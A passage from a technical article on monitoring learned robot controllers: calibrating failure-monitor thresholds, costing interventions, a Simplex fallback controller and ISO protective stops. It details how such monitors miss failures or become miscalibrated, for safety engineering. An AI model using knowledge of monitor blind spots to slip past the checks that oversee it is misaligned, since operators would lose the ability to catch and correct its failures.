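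One odd run can set the threshold too high. Perhaps somebody walked past the camera during the run that reached 0.74. At the 5% setting, this run alone determines the threshold, so the monitor would miss a failing run that peaked at 0.60. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded score is high enough to support a 5% guarantee.

Seligmann and colleagues had this problem with 20 calibration runs per task. On a task with blocks, the Mahalanobis distance separated X-VLA's failures from its successes fairly well when they considered all possible thresholds, but at the calibrated threshold it caught only 7% of the failures.

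FIPER and Foresight let the threshold vary during a run, since a score that is normal near the end may be alarming at the start. Foresight uses the formula

δ_t = μ_t + q × σ_t

where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t and σ_t is their usual spread. The engineer finds each calibration run's largest deviation from the average, measured in units of σ_t, and chooses q from the ranking of these deviations. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant threshold because their runs varied too much in length.

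The rule for combining signals also affects the false-alarm guarantee. If each of FIPER's two scores has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the combined rate is also at most 5%, because both scores must cross their thresholds to raise an alarm. Under VLA-FAIL's rule, where either signal can raise an alarm, the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

The guarantee covers the rate of false alarms on successful runs, averaged over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. It does not cover the share of failures the monitor catches, so even a monitor that produced random numbers could satisfy it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. A conformal threshold would count as statistical evidence.

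A change in the workplace can invalidate the calculation. Suppose new lamps add 0.20 to every score without affecting the robot's success. With the threshold at 0.41, 11 of the 19 successful runs would now cause an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 58% instead of 10%. A change that lowered the scores would hide failures. Retraining the controller can also shift the scores, so the engineer needs new calibration runs after retraining or a change in the workplace. The detector in *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) sets its initial threshold at a percentile of the scores from successful runs, then adjusts it after misses and false alarms.

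### How many failures the monitors catch

The VLA-FAIL tests included six tasks on real robots, with about 80 runs per task for each controller. The table shows the combined monitor's results at thresholds that Seligmann and colleagues calibrated for a 5% false-alarm rate per signal.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
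| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Cups | 96% | 8% | – | – |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The cups row has a gap because the π0.5 figures are probably a copying error. The paper prints identical figures for both controllers there, although its other results for the two differ widely.

Some of the false-alarm rates are based on very few runs. In the Stack T task with X-VLA, 20 successful runs were used for calibration and, judging by the published accuracy figures, only about one was left for testing, so the 0% rate means very little. The 33% rate for π0.5 on the drawer task is based on roughly 40 successful runs and is far above the intended 5%.

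No single signal worked in every test. Seligmann and colleagues tested FIPER's entropy score without FIPER's unfamiliarity check. The score caught 77% of π0.5's failures on the mixer task, more than twice as many as VLA-FAIL, but only 13% on the drawer task. STAC caught all of X-VLA's failures on the cups task and none on the other five tasks. VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's activations and plans look normal. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people.

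Foresight's real-robot tests covered four settings. A small ReactorX arm put objects into a basket under three controllers, and a larger Franka arm picked up toys. Foresight's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of SAFE. Neither exceeded 0.89, and which one did better depended on the controller. A simple unfamiliarity score beat Foresight in one setting, with 0.82 against 0.79.

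In simulation, Foresight's balanced accuracy fell from 0.94 on tasks of about 250 steps to 0.78 on household tasks of about 8,600 steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. A monitor with a score of 0.78 could catch 78% of failures and raise false alarms on 22% of successes, or catch 96% and raise false alarms on 40%, which would be very different for an operator.

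#### How early the alarm comes

VLA-FAIL measures timing as the fraction of a run that has passed when the alarm comes, and counts a missed failure as a full run. It summarises this fraction over many thresholds, which is useful for comparing monitors on one task but does not give a warning time in seconds. Measuring how long before a failure the alarm comes would require someone to mark when the run failed, and Seligmann and colleagues consider that moment arbitrary if the robot can try again.

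Run length can also make a monitor look better than it is. A successful run ends when the task is complete, while a failed one often continues until the time limit, so a score that rises with time will separate the two almost perfectly. *EgoOddball* (2026) audits this effect and cites a test in which counting action chunks alone gave a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.000. SAFE guarded against the effect by cutting every run to the length of the shortest one for that task. In Foresight's tests on the small arm, all runs under a given controller had the same number of chunks, so chunk counts could not explain those results.

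### When an unfamiliar scene is harmless

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, argue that a monitor should detect failure rather than unfamiliarity. A capable controller may cope with a new tablecloth or lamp, in which case a human takeover would only disrupt its work. Failures also occur in familiar scenes, when a part slips, an arm blocks the camera or small errors accumulate. *EqC* therefore labels runs by outcome alone, so an alarm on a successful run counts as a false alarm however unfamiliar the scene was.

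The controller improves a random plan step by step, using a learned "energy" function that scores how well an action suits the situation. The monitor checks whether the energy changes during this process as it did for human demonstrations. If the mismatch stays above a threshold for several planning steps in a row, the monitor raises an alarm.

In simulation, this monitor caught 77.9% of failures with 8.5% false alarms. An earlier method, based on the controller's training loss, caught 61.3% with 10.2% false alarms. When the energy-based monitor raised an alarm, an average of 45.5% of the permitted running time remained, compared with 33.3% for the earlier method. This measures time left before the run's limit, so an alarm just after the robot dropped a part could still score well. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used 1,203 separate runs, including failures, to choose a threshold that would catch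 as many failures as possible with about 10% false alarms. A factory would need its own labelled failures to do the same.

The argument against treating every unfamiliar scene as a failure is convincing. The experiment supports the energy signal, but it does not show that detecting unfamiliarity is useless, because it did not compare the energy signal with an unfamiliarity detector.

Unfamiliarity is still worth monitoring. In the VLA-FAIL tests, the Mahalanobis distance often gave an earlier alarm than the inconsistency between plans, because it can rise before the arm moves erratically. It was also better at catching robots that kept repeating the same failed action. Römer and colleagues designed FIPER to raise an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the plans are uncertain, because controllers can handle some new situations.

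Unfamiliarity also helps check the monitor itself. A conformal threshold is valid only while conditions resemble those during calibration, and a lasting rise in unfamiliarity suggests they no longer do. The robot may still be working well, so stopping it would be premature, but the engineer should inspect more of its work and consider recalibrating the threshold.

### Slow decline over many runs

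All these monitors check one run at a time, so they can miss a slow decline, such as one from dust building up on a lens. Since the 1920s, manufacturers have detected such declines with control charts, which plot a quality measure over time and signal when the measure moves further from its normal level than chance would explain.

For a learned controller, the chart should plot audited outcomes, such as the errors in a sample of sorted objects, not the controller's confidence. The sample must be random and include runs without an alarm, or the inspectors will never find the failures that the monitor missed.

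Suppose inspectors check 100 objects per shift and the arm normally misplaces four. The standard deviation of this count is √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2. A conventional chart puts its limit three standard deviations above the average, just below ten, so ten errors in a shift would trigger an investigation. This works well for a sudden fault. But if the error rate rises gradually to 6%, only about 8% of shifts will have ten or more errors, and the chart will take an average of 13 shifts to signal.

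A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small, lasting changes. After each shift, the manager takes the number of errors, subtracts five, which is halfway between the normal four and the unwanted six, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With a limit of 8, the chart signals in the sixth of these invented shifts, even though none of them had ten errors:

| Shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
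|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 objects | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Running total | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The chart shows that results have worsened, but not why. A delivery of unusually dark parts could raise the error count even if the controller had not changed. Separate error counts for each product and lighting condition make such causes easier to find. If the autonomy ratio falls while errors stay steady, the arm needs the worker's help more often but is no less accurate when it acts alone.

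The same audits can test the conformal threshold. If the manager set a 5% limit on false alarms and the monitor raised an alarm on 15 of 100 audited successes, the calibration probably no longer fits the workplace.

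## Deciding whether an alarm should trigger an intervention

A monitor that predicts failure accurately can still make a robot perform worse. Its alarm may come when no available action can save the task, or it may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Before acting on an alarm, people need to know how the intervention affects both failing runs and runs that would otherwise succeed, which detection scores don't measure.

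### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

If only the success of the task matters, the decision depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and s the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × s

so intervening helps only if p is greater than s / (r + s).

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to software agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Their monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.94, yet acting on its alarms cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. At those rates, it helps only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. The agent failed 89%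 of the time, so the rule correctly predicted a small gain.

The same trade-off applies to robots. In *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra supervised a vision-language-action model controlling a robot in 200 simulated household scenes. When the robot stalled, Astra normally reworded the instruction first and took over the arm only if that failed. The robot succeeded in 115 scenes alone and in 141 with supervision. With supervision, it succeeded in 37 scenes where it had failed alone, but failed in 11 where it had succeeded alone. Astra had taken over the arm in nine of those 11.

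Some of the 37 gains were probably luck. In ten of them, Astra neither changed the instruction nor took over, and nine of those ten also succeeded when the researchers repeated the original instruction at regular intervals. The gain was also small on single-skill tasks, which the robot completed 82% of the time alone. Three more losses there would have cancelled it.

Two runs with the same risk of failure can also differ in how much an intervention would help. When a robot drops a part, the chance of failure may be 90% whether the part lands within the arm's reach or rolls behind the machine, but recovery is only worth attempting in the first case. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor for software agents on the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. With no other changes, the benefit lost through wrong decisions fell from 0.51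 to 0.09 on their scale.

### The last useful moment

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured how late an alarm can come and still be useful. Their robot arm carries a box on a flat tray at full speed. Once the box slides fast enough, even an emergency stop cannot keep it on the tray. They found the last useful moment by repeating the same movement:

1. Record a run in which the box falls, and note the time of the fall.
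2. Repeat the movement and stop the arm halfway to that time.
3. If the box stays on the tray, try a later stop. If it falls, try an earlier one.
4. Keep halving the interval until only the latest successful stop remains.

They did this in simulation and on a real arm, where they collected 254 runs. They counted any alarm after the last useful moment as a false alarm because it came too late to save the box. On the real arm, 94.4% of the best version's alarms were correct and in time, and it missed fewer than 2% of failures outright.

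On average, the alarm came 93% of the way to the last useful moment. Shangguan and colleagues prefer a late alarm, as long as it is in time, because the arm gets more work done before it stops. But if the last useful moment came 0.6 seconds into a movement, such an alarm would leave about 40 milliseconds, which might be enough for an automatic stop but not for a person to react.

False alarms do less harm when the intervention is milder. In one demonstration, a box carried by a robot arm at full speed fell after 0.86 seconds of a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. When the arm slowed down as the predicted risk rose, it delivered the box in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

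*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar deadline to repairs. The robot normally carries out a plan of 50 movements before the controller looks at new pictures. A monitor compares the incoming pictures with a world model's predictions, and when they diverge, the controller rewrites the rest of the plan. An alarm counts as timely only if the new plan can take effect before it is too late for any of the tested repairs to work. In simulated kitchens with deliberate disturbances, the monitor raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of failures and a needless one in 4.8% of normal successful runs.

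The repair rescued 16.9% of the interrupted runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. By the rule above, the repair helps if more than about 14% of interrupted runs would otherwise fail. Its benefit depended heavily on speed. The robot succeeded in 55.8% of disturbed runs if the new plan took effect at once, 47.6% after a delay of 0.3 seconds and 31.4% after a full second. It succeeded in 34.0% if it ignored the alarm and waited for the next scheduled plan, so a repair that took a second was worse than no repair.

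Even an early alarm is no use for some failures. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) simulated robots that could push objects off a table or scatter loose material beyond retrieval. Software could accurately predict which states were irrecoverable, but it prevented failures mainly where the robot was physically able to avoid those states.

### Replaying failed runs

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) evaluated late alarms, spoiled runs and the burden of intervening together. It tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks, many with altered conditions. Of the 1,562 runs, 262 failed. The researchers saved the full simulator and controller state every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted runs from these checkpoints 128,340 times in total to see what different actions would have achieved.

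They compared letting the robot continue with having it carry out a scripted recovery: freeze, lower and open the gripper if the last gripper command called for it, back away, settle, and return control to the learned controller. The script took 20 or 30 steps. Each run had a limit of 220 steps, including those before the checkpoint.

A checkpoint is recoverable if at least one available action has an estimated success rate of 50% or more. The recoverability horizon is the latest recoverable checkpoint in a run. The researchers replayed each action four times, or 16 times in borderline cases, and estimated its success rate cautiously, so an action would need at least three successes in four replays to meet the threshold.

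In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 of 481 task variants.

| Available actions | Failures with a recoverable checkpoint | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | Step 64 |

In 52 of the failures, no checkpoint was recoverable if the robot just carried on. In the other 14, carrying on worked only by chance, because the researchers had added small random disturbances to the arm's movements during the replays. Without the disturbances, it never worked in the 61 failures that they could replay exactly. The scripted recovery still produced recoverable checkpoints in 31 of those 61, so its benefit did not depend on the disturbances.

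The same script was less useful with π0.5, where each action alone made 25 of 55 failures recoverable and the median horizon was earlier with the script than without it. On a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened with stronger disturbances, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. The horizon therefore depends on the available actions as well as the robot's situation. It also depends on the deadline, because a robot that could finish the task may not have enough steps left.

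Most alarms came too late for the robot to recover by continuing. In failures with both an alarm and a horizon, each monitor raised its alarm after the horizon more than half the time. This does not prove that the monitors were badly timed, because the horizon was often so early that randomly timed alarms would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

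An alarm that comes too late to save an attempt can still save time, because the operator can stop the robot, reset the scene and start again instead of letting the robot finish an attempt that will fail. But if the alarm is false, the operator stops a run that would have succeeded. The break-even false-alarm rate is the rate at which these savings and losses are equal.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure cost in resets and assume that a typical successful run, which takes 97 steps, costs 0.1 resets. Each step therefore costs about 0.00103 resets. The other inputs below come from OpenVLA-OFT's main test, with a monitor that measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between planning steps.

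| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t_d | Mean time of alarms in failed runs | Step 133.0 |
| T_s | Mean natural length of the successful runs with false alarms | 116.0 steps |
| t_fa | Mean time of false alarms | Step 61.9 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 resets |
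| C | Expected cost of completing a task if nobody intervenes | 0.2972 resets |

A failed run needs a reset whether the operator stops it early or not, so an early stop saves only the remaining steps. The average saving per attempt is

p × d × c × (T_f − t_d)

A false alarm adds a reset and the cost of completing the task from the start, but saves the steps that the interrupted run still had to do. If f is the false-alarm rate, the average loss per attempt is

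(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)]

Setting the two equal and solving for f gives the break-even rate:

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)]

With the values in the table, catching a failure saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.0897 resets. A false alarm loses the equivalent of 1 + 0.2972 − 0.0558 = 1.2414 resets, nearly 14 times as much as a caught failure saves. The break-even rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.2414 = 1.01%.

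The observed false-alarm rate was 7.25%, even though the researchers had chosen the threshold on other runs to give 5%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 121 of 137 failures, saving time worth 10.8 resets. It would also interrupt about 63 successful runs, losing the equivalent of 78 resets. Acting on the alarms used the equivalent of 0.0835 more resets per completed task than ignoring them.

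Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would save time overall in this test only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.8% to 3.3%. The common target of 5% is too high here because resets take too long relative to the time they save. Restarting a software agent takes much less time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts unpromising runs and, at a 5% false-alarm rate, reduces the amount of text the model processes by 14.6% to 20.4%.

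#### If failures are more common

More frequent failures give the monitor more chances to save time, but they also make every restart riskier. The value of C therefore has to change along with p. It equals the average cost of a successful run, about 0.102 resets here, plus the expected cost of the failures before it:

C = 0.102 + p / (1 − p) × (1 + c × T_f)

If 34% of runs fail, C rises from 0.297 to 0.734. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even rate is 0.515 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.678, or about 2.4%, so the observed false-alarm rate of 7.25% would still be too high. This recalculation uses the published inputs, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do not report the result.

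Other monitors can do better under such conditions. One monitor, modelled on SAFE, learns from the controller's internal activations. On a weakened robot that failed in 34% of runs, it reduced resets per completed task by 0.043. The case against acting on alarms is therefore strongest for robots that rarely fail.

### Detection scores and intervention value

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also checked whether a buyer could have foreseen these losses from the usual detection scores. They evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test set with five measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 resulting verdicts, though the verdicts overlap and so are not 75 independent tests. Yet when the researchers measured intervention value instead, none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening.

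The simple rule of stopping every unfinished run at step 168 also did better than the gripper monitor. It required only 0.0038 more resets per completed task than never stopping, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule uses no sensors and cannot detect failures, but few successful runs last that long.

When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, a larger improvement than expected from the detection scores. Even so, no monitor clearly beat leaving the robot alone in the two main tests. When the researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test runs in five of eight cases.

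These results are limited to simulations in which all 262 failures were timeouts, with no damage or injuries. The researchers assumed the values used to weigh outcomes, but the gripper monitor still produced a net loss when they varied the value of a successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The model also assumes that a new attempt has an average chance of success, which is optimistic if the same awkward part is still on the table. It leaves out the risk that people will stop heeding a monitor that often interrupts them unnecessarily.

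### When a missed failure can hurt someone

The low break-even rate depends on failures being harmless. Suppose that each failure without an alarm causes additional harm worth h resets, and that a stop always prevents it. Catching a failure then saves h as well as the remaining steps. C also rises, by h × p / (1 − p), because an attempt after a false alarm may itself end in a harmful failure. Recalculating with OpenVLA-OFT's inputs gives these illustrative rates:

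| Harm per missed failure | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 0.6 resets | 7.2% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% |
| 10 resets | 49.8% |
| 100 resets | 81.6% |

If a failure did only as much harm as 0.6 resets, perhaps by scratching a part, that would be enough to justify roughly the false-alarm rate the researchers observed. However great the harm, the break-even rate never exceeds 87.9%, the share of failures the monitor catches, because above that rate needless restarts would create more harmful failures than the monitor prevented.

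Assuming that a stop always prevents the harm overstates the benefit of stopping, because the average alarm came at step 133 and the arm might have hit someone at step 50. The loss assigned to a false alarm should also include the danger of the interruption itself, such as the arm backing into a person.

It is safer to handle injuries with separate protective stops that stay on regardless of the break-even calculation. A manager should not account for injuries by entering a large value for h, since a large enough value would justify stopping almost any run. The break-even rate is for alarms whose consequences are delay, wasted labour and damaged parts.

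### A learned corrector against a simple retreat

A repair that lets the robot continue avoids a reset, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested one such repair with π0.5 on four simulated tasks. When a monitor detected a stall, a small neural network took control for 40 steps, then returned control to π0.5. The researchers had trained this corrector on successful rescues by a planner that could read the simulator's full state.

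The experiment included 3,888 pairs of attempts, with each pair starting from the same scene, once with the corrector and once without. Because π0.5 chooses its movements partly at random, the experiment also included a placebo, which was another uncorrected run from the same scene. Three uncorrected runs from the same scene produced different outcomes in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task.

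The corrector clearly helped on one task, hitting a block with a hammer, where it raised the success rate from 54.0% to 67.5%. Of the runs that had failed, 63.5% succeeded with the corrector and 43.2% succeeded in the placebo run, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues could have happened without any correction. The researchers detected no gain on the other three tasks.

They then replaced the corrector with a simple script that moved the arm back towards its position 120 steps earlier. This raised success on the hammer task by 14.9 points with the same monitor and by 15.3 points with a timer instead. Pausing the arm had almost no effect, so the gain seems to have come from moving the arm away from the stalled position. The differences between the corrector and the retreats were too small to show which was best, but the tests did not consistently establish that they were equivalent.

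The timer's success weakens the case for an elaborate monitor, because the timer started the retreat at step 148 if the robot had not finished, without checking whether anything was wrong. But the retreat did not help on the other tasks, and on one of them it turned more successes into failures than the placebo did. On a real robot, a badly timed retreat could also cause a collision.

Sheng and colleagues tried to filter out false alarms, meaning those on runs that would recover without help. On the hammer task, the corrector rescued 63.5% of failures but turned 29.1% of successes into failures, so ignoring an alarm on a failing run does more harm than ignoring a false alarm does good. A filter would therefore raise the success rate only if at least 68.6% of the alarms it removed were false, and the best filter reached 63.3%.

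If a robot can tell at the end of an attempt that it has failed, and can reset the scene, it can try again instead of using either repair. Sheng and colleagues calculate from the placebo results that retrying would raise success on the hammer task by about 19.9 points, but they did not test this. A fair comparison must therefore allow each method the same number of attempts, as *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) also recommends for coding agents.

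### Setting a threshold from one's own logs

For stop-and-reset, a manager can estimate the best threshold from ordinary records:

1. Choose the action first, and express its cost and the cost of a failure in one unit, such as seconds. If different failures need different actions, do a separate calculation for each. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) demonstrates a monitor that predicts the type of failure for this purpose, though only as a proof of concept.
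2. Run the monitor silently, with all protective stops still active. Record its score throughout each run, along with the run's length and outcome.
3. Apply several possible thresholds to the records. For each one, count the failures caught and the false alarms, and note when the alarms would have come.
4. Calculate the time saved and lost at each threshold, and include the option of never intervening.
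5. Test the chosen threshold on new runs, using the false-alarm rate that actually occurs instead of the target.

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 silent runs fail, and each failed run continues until a 60-second limit. Successful runs take 30 seconds and a reset takes 40. Without intervention, a task takes an average of 30 + (100/900) × (60 + 40) = 41.1 seconds to complete. Stopping a run because of a false alarm 15 seconds in adds 40 + 41.1 − 15 = 66.1 seconds.

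| Threshold | Failures caught | Mean alarm time in failed runs | Time saved | False alarms | Time lost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 20 s | 3,600 s | 90 | 5,950 s | −2,350 s |
| Medium | 70 | 25 s | 2,450 s | 27 | 1,785 s | 665 s |
| High | 40 | 30 s | 1,200 s | 9 | 595 s | 605 s |
| Never intervene | 0 | – | 0 s | 0 | 0 s | 0 s |

The low threshold catches the most failures but wastes the most time. The medium threshold performs slightly better than the high one, but one more false alarm would reverse their order, so the manager needs more data to choose between them. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful runs with no false alarms.

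Logs alone cannot establish whether an alarm should trigger a retreat or another repair, because they do not show what the repair would have done. Where a failure is harmless, the manager can let a random half of the alarms trigger the repair and compare the outcomes with the other half. Sheng and colleagues suggest a few hundred paired runs. In their data, 324 pairs were enough to identify the hammer task as worth correcting, but another task that looked unsuitable after 324 pairs was close to break-even after 972.

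The manager should repeat the calculation whenever the controller improves. If OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate in the main test halved and the other inputs stayed the same, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall from 1.0% to about 0.5%. Acting on the monitor's alarms might then no longer be worthwhile.

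## Deciding who intervenes, and handing control over and back

An alarm that requires action has to reach a person or an automatic system that can act in time. A person is usually better at working out what has gone wrong, but an automatic stop takes only a fraction of a second. The manager has to choose between them for each kind of failure before the robot starts work, since there may be no time to choose once a failure begins.

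### Time, knowledge and authority

A person can intervene only if

time left before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the action to take effect

The manager should base this sum on operators' slow responses. If operators take four seconds on average but sometimes twelve, a design that allows them five seconds will regularly fail.

If a person would be too late, the machine has to act by itself, even if its action is crude. If there is enough time, the person who intervenes should have both the knowledge the machine lacks and the authority to use it. The knowledge and the authority may belong to two different people. A co-worker may see that a part is cracked but have no right to scrap the batch, so the time it takes to reach someone who does should count when judging whether a person can intervene in time.

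The times in these three examples are illustrative:

| Case | Time left | Time a person needs | Missing knowledge | Who intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand enters the arm's path | 0.3 seconds | About 1 second | None | The machine stops |
| The arm fails to grasp a part | Minutes, if the arm can wait | Up to a minute | Whether the part is damaged or out of place | The machine retries, then a person takes over |
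| Accuracy falls for a week | Days | Hours | Whether the lens, the parts or the controller changed | The manager, after a technician has looked |

When a hand is in the robot's way, the robot should stop itself, because a person may not react in time. The reason the hand is there doesn't affect the decision, and the manager has already authorized the robot to stop.

A part lying on the table after a failed grasp harms nobody, so there is time to call a person. The machine can still run a scripted retry first if tests have shown that this is worthwhile. The manager should limit retries, because repeated failures probably have a cause that the script cannot fix, such as an oily part or a camera that has moved. If the part has rolled towards a moving belt, there may be only seconds to act, and the machine should stop the belt before anyone investigates.

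The manager decides how to respond to the falling accuracy, and can order retraining or take the robot out of service. Automatic retraining on the latest data would be risky, as the sorting arm's second decline showed. In the meantime, co-workers can sort doubtful parts by hand if the manager has authorised this.

A machine can also give a person more time to decide. If a robot arm slows down or holds still as soon as an alarm goes off, the time available may grow from half a second to several minutes. Many good designs therefore combine an immediate automatic action with a human decision about what happens next.

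### A trusted controller in reserve

When a machine has to act alone, engineers want it to do something they trust more than the learned controller. They can use the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001) and which is also used in flight control and spacecraft. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not do the high-performance controller's job.

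Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small example in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole at its end upright. A neural network normally balances the pole, with a conventional controller in reserve.

The monitor has to switch while the conventional controller can still save the pole. Nesti and colleagues therefore estimated its region of attraction, the set of states from which it can bring the pole back to balance. A state *x* consists of the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole. From these four numbers, the monitor calculates an instability index:

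index = xᵀPx

The matrix P describes an ellipsoid that fits inside the region of attraction. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor checks it every two milliseconds and works as follows:

1. While the index is below 1, the neural network stays in control.
2. When the index reaches 1, the conventional controller takes over.
3. When the index has fallen below 0.1, the neural network resumes.

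Because the index is quadratic, 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the distance from perfect balance to the edge. The conventional controller must therefore bring the pole well back inside the region before it returns control to the network. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are recent, so a frozen computer can trigger the switch too.

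The monitor needs a sound estimate of the region of attraction and must switch controllers early enough, but it doesn't have to identify what is wrong with the neural network. A single bad command could move the pole outside the region before the next check, so a strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state. Nesti and colleagues omitted this prediction because the problem never arose in their experiments. They also tested points on the ellipsoid's edge in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%. The conventional controller did not fail from any point tested, although sampling cannot rule out failure from others.

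A region that is too small causes needless switches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by providing several safe controllers and calculating the region for the current conditions. This lets the learned controller operate in a larger region before the monitor intervenes. In their tests, this method kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when its main controller had learned by imitation.

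Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because, in principle, engineers can retrain the controller without having to prove again that the whole machine is safe. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying the monitor removes this advantage. This could happen if engineers test the monitor only in situations that the current controller produces, because a retrained controller may get the machine into others.

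The architecture also needs a definition of safety that software can check. For a pole, this is a set of angles and speeds, and for a vehicle it can be a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. No such formula describes a badly folded towel or a red part in the blue box. Kim and colleagues find little formal support for safety in long tasks involving contact with objects, and call interventions triggered by uncertainty immature. Simplex can therefore keep an arm within its physical limits, but it leaves most task failures to other monitors and to people.

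### Protective stops

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safety system triggers automatically. Its 2025 edition includes the requirements for shared workspaces that were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. That edition uses "collaborative" to describe applications rather than robots, since an arm that is safe holding a foam block may be dangerous holding a knife.

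One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows down or stops if that distance becomes too short. The minimum distance includes how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, how far the robot travels before and during braking, and allowances for the person's reach and for measurement errors.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's usual assumption. The arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the stop has to begin at a distance of 1.09 metres. If stopping the arm depended on a co-worker who took a second to press a button, the distance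 would be 3.43 metres, too much for two people working at the same bench.

Another method, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps its force below a limit for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit for a hand trapped between the robot and a surface at 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

To avoid shared faults, these functions should not depend on the learned controller or its monitor.

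### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine can be dangerous. If the balancing machine's motor stops, the pole falls, and a two-legged robot that stops in mid-step falls too. An arm with a vacuum gripper may drop its load when it loses power, and a heat gun that stops moving can burn whatever is in front of it. A driverless taxi that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going.

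A stop can also prolong an injury. If a robot arm has trapped somebody's hand against a table, locking the brakes keeps the hand there. Workers need a way to release the brakes or push the arm back, and they need to learn it before an accident happens.

Engineers can choose among three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but keeps the power on. Category 2 suits an arm that has to hold a load, but a fault in the motor control could make the arm move again, so a safety system has to check that it stays still. The safest choice may change during a job, because a gripper can stop anywhere when it is empty but should first tilt the container upright if it is pouring hot liquid.

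### When the person decides to take over

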